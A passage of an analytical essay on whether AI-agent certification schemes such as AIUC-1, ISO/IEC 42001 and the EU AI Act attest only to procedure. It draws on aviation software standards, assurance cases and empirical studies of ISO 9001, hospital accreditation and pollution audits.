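| C011 | Quarterly outside tests for out-of-scope outputs, such as healthcare advice | Probably not |
| C012 | Quarterly outside tests for further risks listed in the agent's risk taxonomy | If the list included misread instructions |

These requirements compare what the agent does with a scope or list of risks fixed beforehand, not with the instruction that prompted the action. AIUC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence would include the tool's permissions, transaction limits, records of calls, and a test in which an assessor tries to provoke unauthorised actions. If the agent misread a request and refunded the wrong customer, with the right tool and within the limit, all of these controls could still work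 as designed. Human approval of sensitive actions might stop the refund, but it is a supplementary control.

Outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI, the British standards body, is one of the auditors and says it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls. In Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a security executive raises three objections. First, the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Second, the vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Third, AIUC writes the rules, tests the agents, certifies them and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. That gives AIUC a reason to detect expensive failures, but less reason to detect the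 loss of an account that a manager wanted to keep if nobody would file an insurance claim for it.

In describing its certificate, AIUC distinguishes certification, which shows conformity with stated criteria, from assurance about a deployment, which evaluates whether the controls suit a particular use and work in it. It says neither guarantees safety. It also warns that if many institutions relied on a few assurance providers or test methods, they could share the same false confidence.

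### What aviation software has to show

Aircraft certifiers have worked on this problem for much longer. Developers of airborne software usually follow the DO-178C standard to satisfy regulators. The number of objectives in the standard depends on how much harm a failure could do, from 26 where the effect would be minor to 71 where it could be catastrophic. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that no objective directly measures the software's contribution to safety, or even its correctness. Each concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether developers reviewed the requirements or how much of the program's structure the tests exercised.

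At the most demanding level, tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deletes an account if the test flag is set and the account dates from February. Three of the manager's accounts are enough:

| Account | Test flag | Created in February | Program's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | yes | delete |
| A4 | no | yes | keep |
| A3 | yes | no | keep |

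A1 and A4 differ only in the flag, and A1 and A3 differ only in the month, so the three tests cover the decision completely. The program passes all of them, but a manager who meant the last 30 days would want A3 deleted and A1 kept.

Under DO-178C, that kind of error is meant to be caught at an earlier stage, when engineers analyse the whole aircraft system and set the software's requirements. The standard's own objectives aim to show that the software meets those requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX had a fault at the earlier stage. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. The software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification allowed one faulty sensor to trigger it repeatedly. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

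In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a workshop that led to a shorter list, with only three properties to show. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains them.

| Property | What the applicant has to show | Counterpart for the manager's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The record of the desired behaviour is correct and complete | The deletion rule captures what the manager wanted |
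| Correctness | The product does what the record describes, in all foreseeable conditions | The agent deletes exactly the accounts that the rule selects |
| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the record doesn't require has no unacceptable impact | The agent's unneeded abilities, such as sending email, do no harm |

Intent requires evidence that the specification captures what was wanted, whereas most schemes assume that it does. A product can have Correctness without Intent, as when the agent follows the name-search rule perfectly and deletes Contest Ltd.

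However, Holloway defines desired behaviour as the needs and constraints that stakeholders have *expressed*, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The applicant has to state the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, but doesn't have to justify it. If the manager never thought about contractors, there may be no expressed need about them to record. In aviation, the safety assessment partly fills this gap because analysts add constraints that no customer requested. The applicant also shows Intent only once, when a product comes up for approval. An agent receives new instructions every day, and someone would have to show Intent again for each.

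### Arguing for a match

Holloway imagines an infallible oracle called Quinn. An official who could ask Quinn whether a product has the three properties would not need to know how it was built. No such oracle exists, so officials need some insight into the development process. In this account, procedure matters as evidence about a result that nobody can inspect completely.

The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Some criteria applied to the product and others to the applicant's process. According to Holloway, case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in both kinds. Daw and Holloway recount in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the group then published the properties without criteria. The group turned to explicit arguments instead, and Wasson and Holloway (2022) offered guidance on writing and judging them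 in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*.

Such an argument, with the evidence for it, is an *assurance case*. If its main claim is that a system is safe for a particular use, engineers call it a safety case. Suppose a supplier wants to show Intent for a rule that will clean up the company's test accounts every month. The main claim is that the rule selects the accounts the managers want deleted and no others. The supplier could divide it as follows:

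| Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt that the supplier has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier asked everyone whose wishes count | A list of the managers and the data-protection officer, with notes of interviews | An auditor may have asked for some accounts to be kept |
| The rule agrees with the managers' wishes | Their verdicts on sample accounts, given before they saw the rule | The sample may contain no contractor's account |
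| The rule includes limits that nobody mentioned | A review of what could go wrong, which added "never delete a customer" | The reviewers may have missed a side effect |

The supplier then has to explain why these three claims together justify the main one. An auditor using a checklist might only ask whether the interviews took place, whereas a reviewer of an assurance case can accept that they all did and still reject the conclusion, for example because all the managers came from one department.

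When an argument of this kind fails, it can also show which part of the case needs better evidence. Daw and Holloway describe a case study of a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The analysts could show Innocuity but couldn't fully show Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative. A regulator would learn more from that result than from a single pass or fail. But Holloway helped to develop the properties, and nobody has shown that products approved this way are safer than others.

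Writing an assurance case can become a routine too, because the format requires an argument but can't ensure that anybody tries to refute it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed an aircraft with a long service record was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

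### The charge that certificates attest to procedure

The critics' argument runs in four steps:

1. An auditor needs checks that a second auditor could repeat with the same result.
2. Whether an action did what an instruction meant offers few such checks.
3. Certification schemes therefore check documents and controls.
4. Passing those checks says little about whether actions comply.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) provides much of the reasoning behind the first and third steps. Power studied how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services. Auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they examine its internal systems of control. Organisations respond by producing the records that make them auditable, and an audit can then reassure people without anyone having examined the work itself. The auditing profession is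 now moving into AI. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American accountants' institute has joined AIUC in offering an independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how documents and controls can come to be accepted in place of results. American civil-rights law forbade discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do, so they created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman and colleagues examined federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. The same could happen under the AI Act. Danish Standards describes the missing standards as a way to translate legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows.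 That helps companies, but it also makes it tempting to treat following the workflow as meeting the requirement.

The second step is mostly right. The working group's failure to find adequate criteria for the Overarching Properties supports it, as does the trouble Im and a colleague had agreeing on whether agents had followed a company's rules. But some parts of compliance allow repeatable checks. For example, two auditors who replay the agent's steps on a copy of the database will agree on whether Contest Ltd is still there.

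The third step is too sweeping. AIUC-1 requires quarterly tests of agents. BSI sells an assessment that tests adapted language models against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) links the launch of such schemes to growing demand for independent testing. But a company can measure fitness for a purpose it has defined more easily than whether an agent understood a request nobody had made before.

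### Certified and uncertified organisations compared

The fourth step is a factual claim, and researchers in other fields have tested similar ones. The main difficulty in testing them is selection, because careful organisations may seek certificates more often than careless ones and would have done better even without them.

Among standards with a long record, ISO 9001, which covers quality management systems, is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel compared California companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching accounts only for recorded differences, so better management could still explain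 both the certification and the growth. Because ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, the weak result on injuries suggests that a certificate for one property is poor evidence for another.

Results were better for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that is aimed directly at injuries. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel studied American workplaces certified under it. Before certification, these workplaces already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others in their industry, which is the selection effect. After certification, the number fell by about another 20% relative to comparable workplaces. This is evidence against the fourth step, since OHSAS 18001 also certifies a management system rather than a result.

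A 2018 study by Miranda Lam and colleagues compared patient outcomes at hospitals accredited by private organisations with those at hospitals inspected by state agencies. It covered more than four million older patients at 4,400 American hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited.

| Within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
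| Deaths, 6 kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The difference in medical deaths did not reach the study's preset threshold for significance. At best, therefore, accreditation added little to what state inspection achieved. The study can't show what would happen without inspection, because every hospital in it was inspected.

Certificates can attract untrustworthy applicants. Benjamin Edelman, an economist, used independent ratings of trustworthiness to compare websites with and without a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. The sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and the standards for getting one were lax enough to admit them.

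An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided the selection problem by using random assignment. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues left some of the 473 factories in the study under this system. For the others, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely, and the factories under them went on to pollute less. The old audits failed because the factories chose and paid the auditors, even though pollution is much easier to measure than compliance with an instruction. The experiment strengthens Zeltser's objection to letting vendors choose their AIUC-1 auditors, and it shows that better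 procedure can improve outcomes.

Graydon and Holloway don't accept aviation's safety record, the best known, as proof that software standards work. Developers' care might explain both their conformance and the safety of their products. Accidents are so rare that many kinds of software haven't flown enough hours to show whether the standards make a difference, and assessors apply the standards with varying strictness. A standard that suited older aircraft might also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones. They also cite some evidence that faulty requirements cause more trouble than faulty implementation, which is what DO-178C checks most closely.

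The fourth step is therefore false as a general rule. Procedure seems to help when the standard addresses the outcome of interest, someone counts that outcome, and the auditor has no reason to overlook failures. Often nobody counts how many instructions are misread. Staff at a factory notice when a worker breaks an arm, and can change their routines in response. But the manager may never discover that the agent misunderstood "last month", so no report reaches the supplier's management system. The critics' conclusion is therefore more plausible for misread instructions than for injuries, though nobody has compared the error rates of certified and uncertified agents for long enough to confirm it.

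### The case for procedure

Procedural certification can be defended on more modest grounds than a guarantee of good results. Graydon and Holloway list several ways a standard might work. It might make developers less likely to repeat known mistakes, teach them good practice, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give certifiers the power to refuse approval until a design improves. They also describe a filter model, in which each requirement may catch faults that the others miss.

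The filter model explains both the strength of procedure and its weakness here. If each of three independent reviews catches 60% of faults, only 0.4³, or 6.4%, get past all three. But if all three reviewers work from the same misreading of an instruction, none of them will catch it.

Some procedures are also necessary for substantive tests to be useful. Without version control, a test of last week's agent may not apply to this week's. AIUC recommends reassessment after changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions or the work the agent does. AIUC-1 also requires logs of an agent's actions, without which nobody could replay a disputed deletion. It requires the vendor to name the person who approves each important change, so that somebody is answerable if the change goes wrong.

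On one point, AIUC's position on procedure favours substantive assurance. When the Financial Stability Board's draft suggested recording an agent's reasoning, AIUC replied that a model's stated reasoning may not match the steps it took, and recommended keeping records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and consequences instead. A third party can check a record that an agent deleted A5, but not the agent's explanation that "we" obviously included the contractor.

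This defence is limited because a standard can meet every known necessary condition and still fail, as Graydon and Holloway note. The checks may be too weak, or the list may omit an important condition. Most AI schemes omit one such condition, compliance with the user's instruction.

### How far the charge holds

ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly procedural. Its supporters would have little reason to object to that description, because the certificate is about managing AI well. A buyer can reasonably treat the certificate as weak evidence that the supplier will notice and correct faults.

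The charge is about half right for the AI Act. The Act sets requirements for the product, including its accuracy, but most providers will show they meet these requirements by examining their own documents. How much can be learned from those documents will depend on which tests the coming standards require. Even rigorous tests would measure how well the product serves the provider's intended purpose, so they would support a claim about compliance with a user's request only where the request matches that purpose.

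DO-178C is more substantive than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The developer has to run the software and compare its behaviour with the requirements, which provides direct evidence of whether the implementation is correct. The standard relies mainly on earlier reviews to check that the requirements match what is wanted. The Overarching Properties explicitly address whether they match, but Holloway's 2019 account is not official guidance, and the properties suit a product developed over years better than a newly typed instruction.

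AIUC-1 mixes procedural and substantive assurance. Its tests can produce good evidence that an agent stays within its permissions, which is useful even if the agent has misunderstood a request. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to look closely at the requirements on safety and society, some of which a vendor can satisfy with documents alone.

The scheme could also cover misread instructions without any change to its text if a vendor added them to its risk taxonomy. C012 would then arguably require outside tests every quarter. The testers could collect real requests, ask the people who wrote them which records they meant, and count how often the agent changed other records. A buyer should ask whether the vendor listed this risk, because a vendor that never did can obtain the same certificate.
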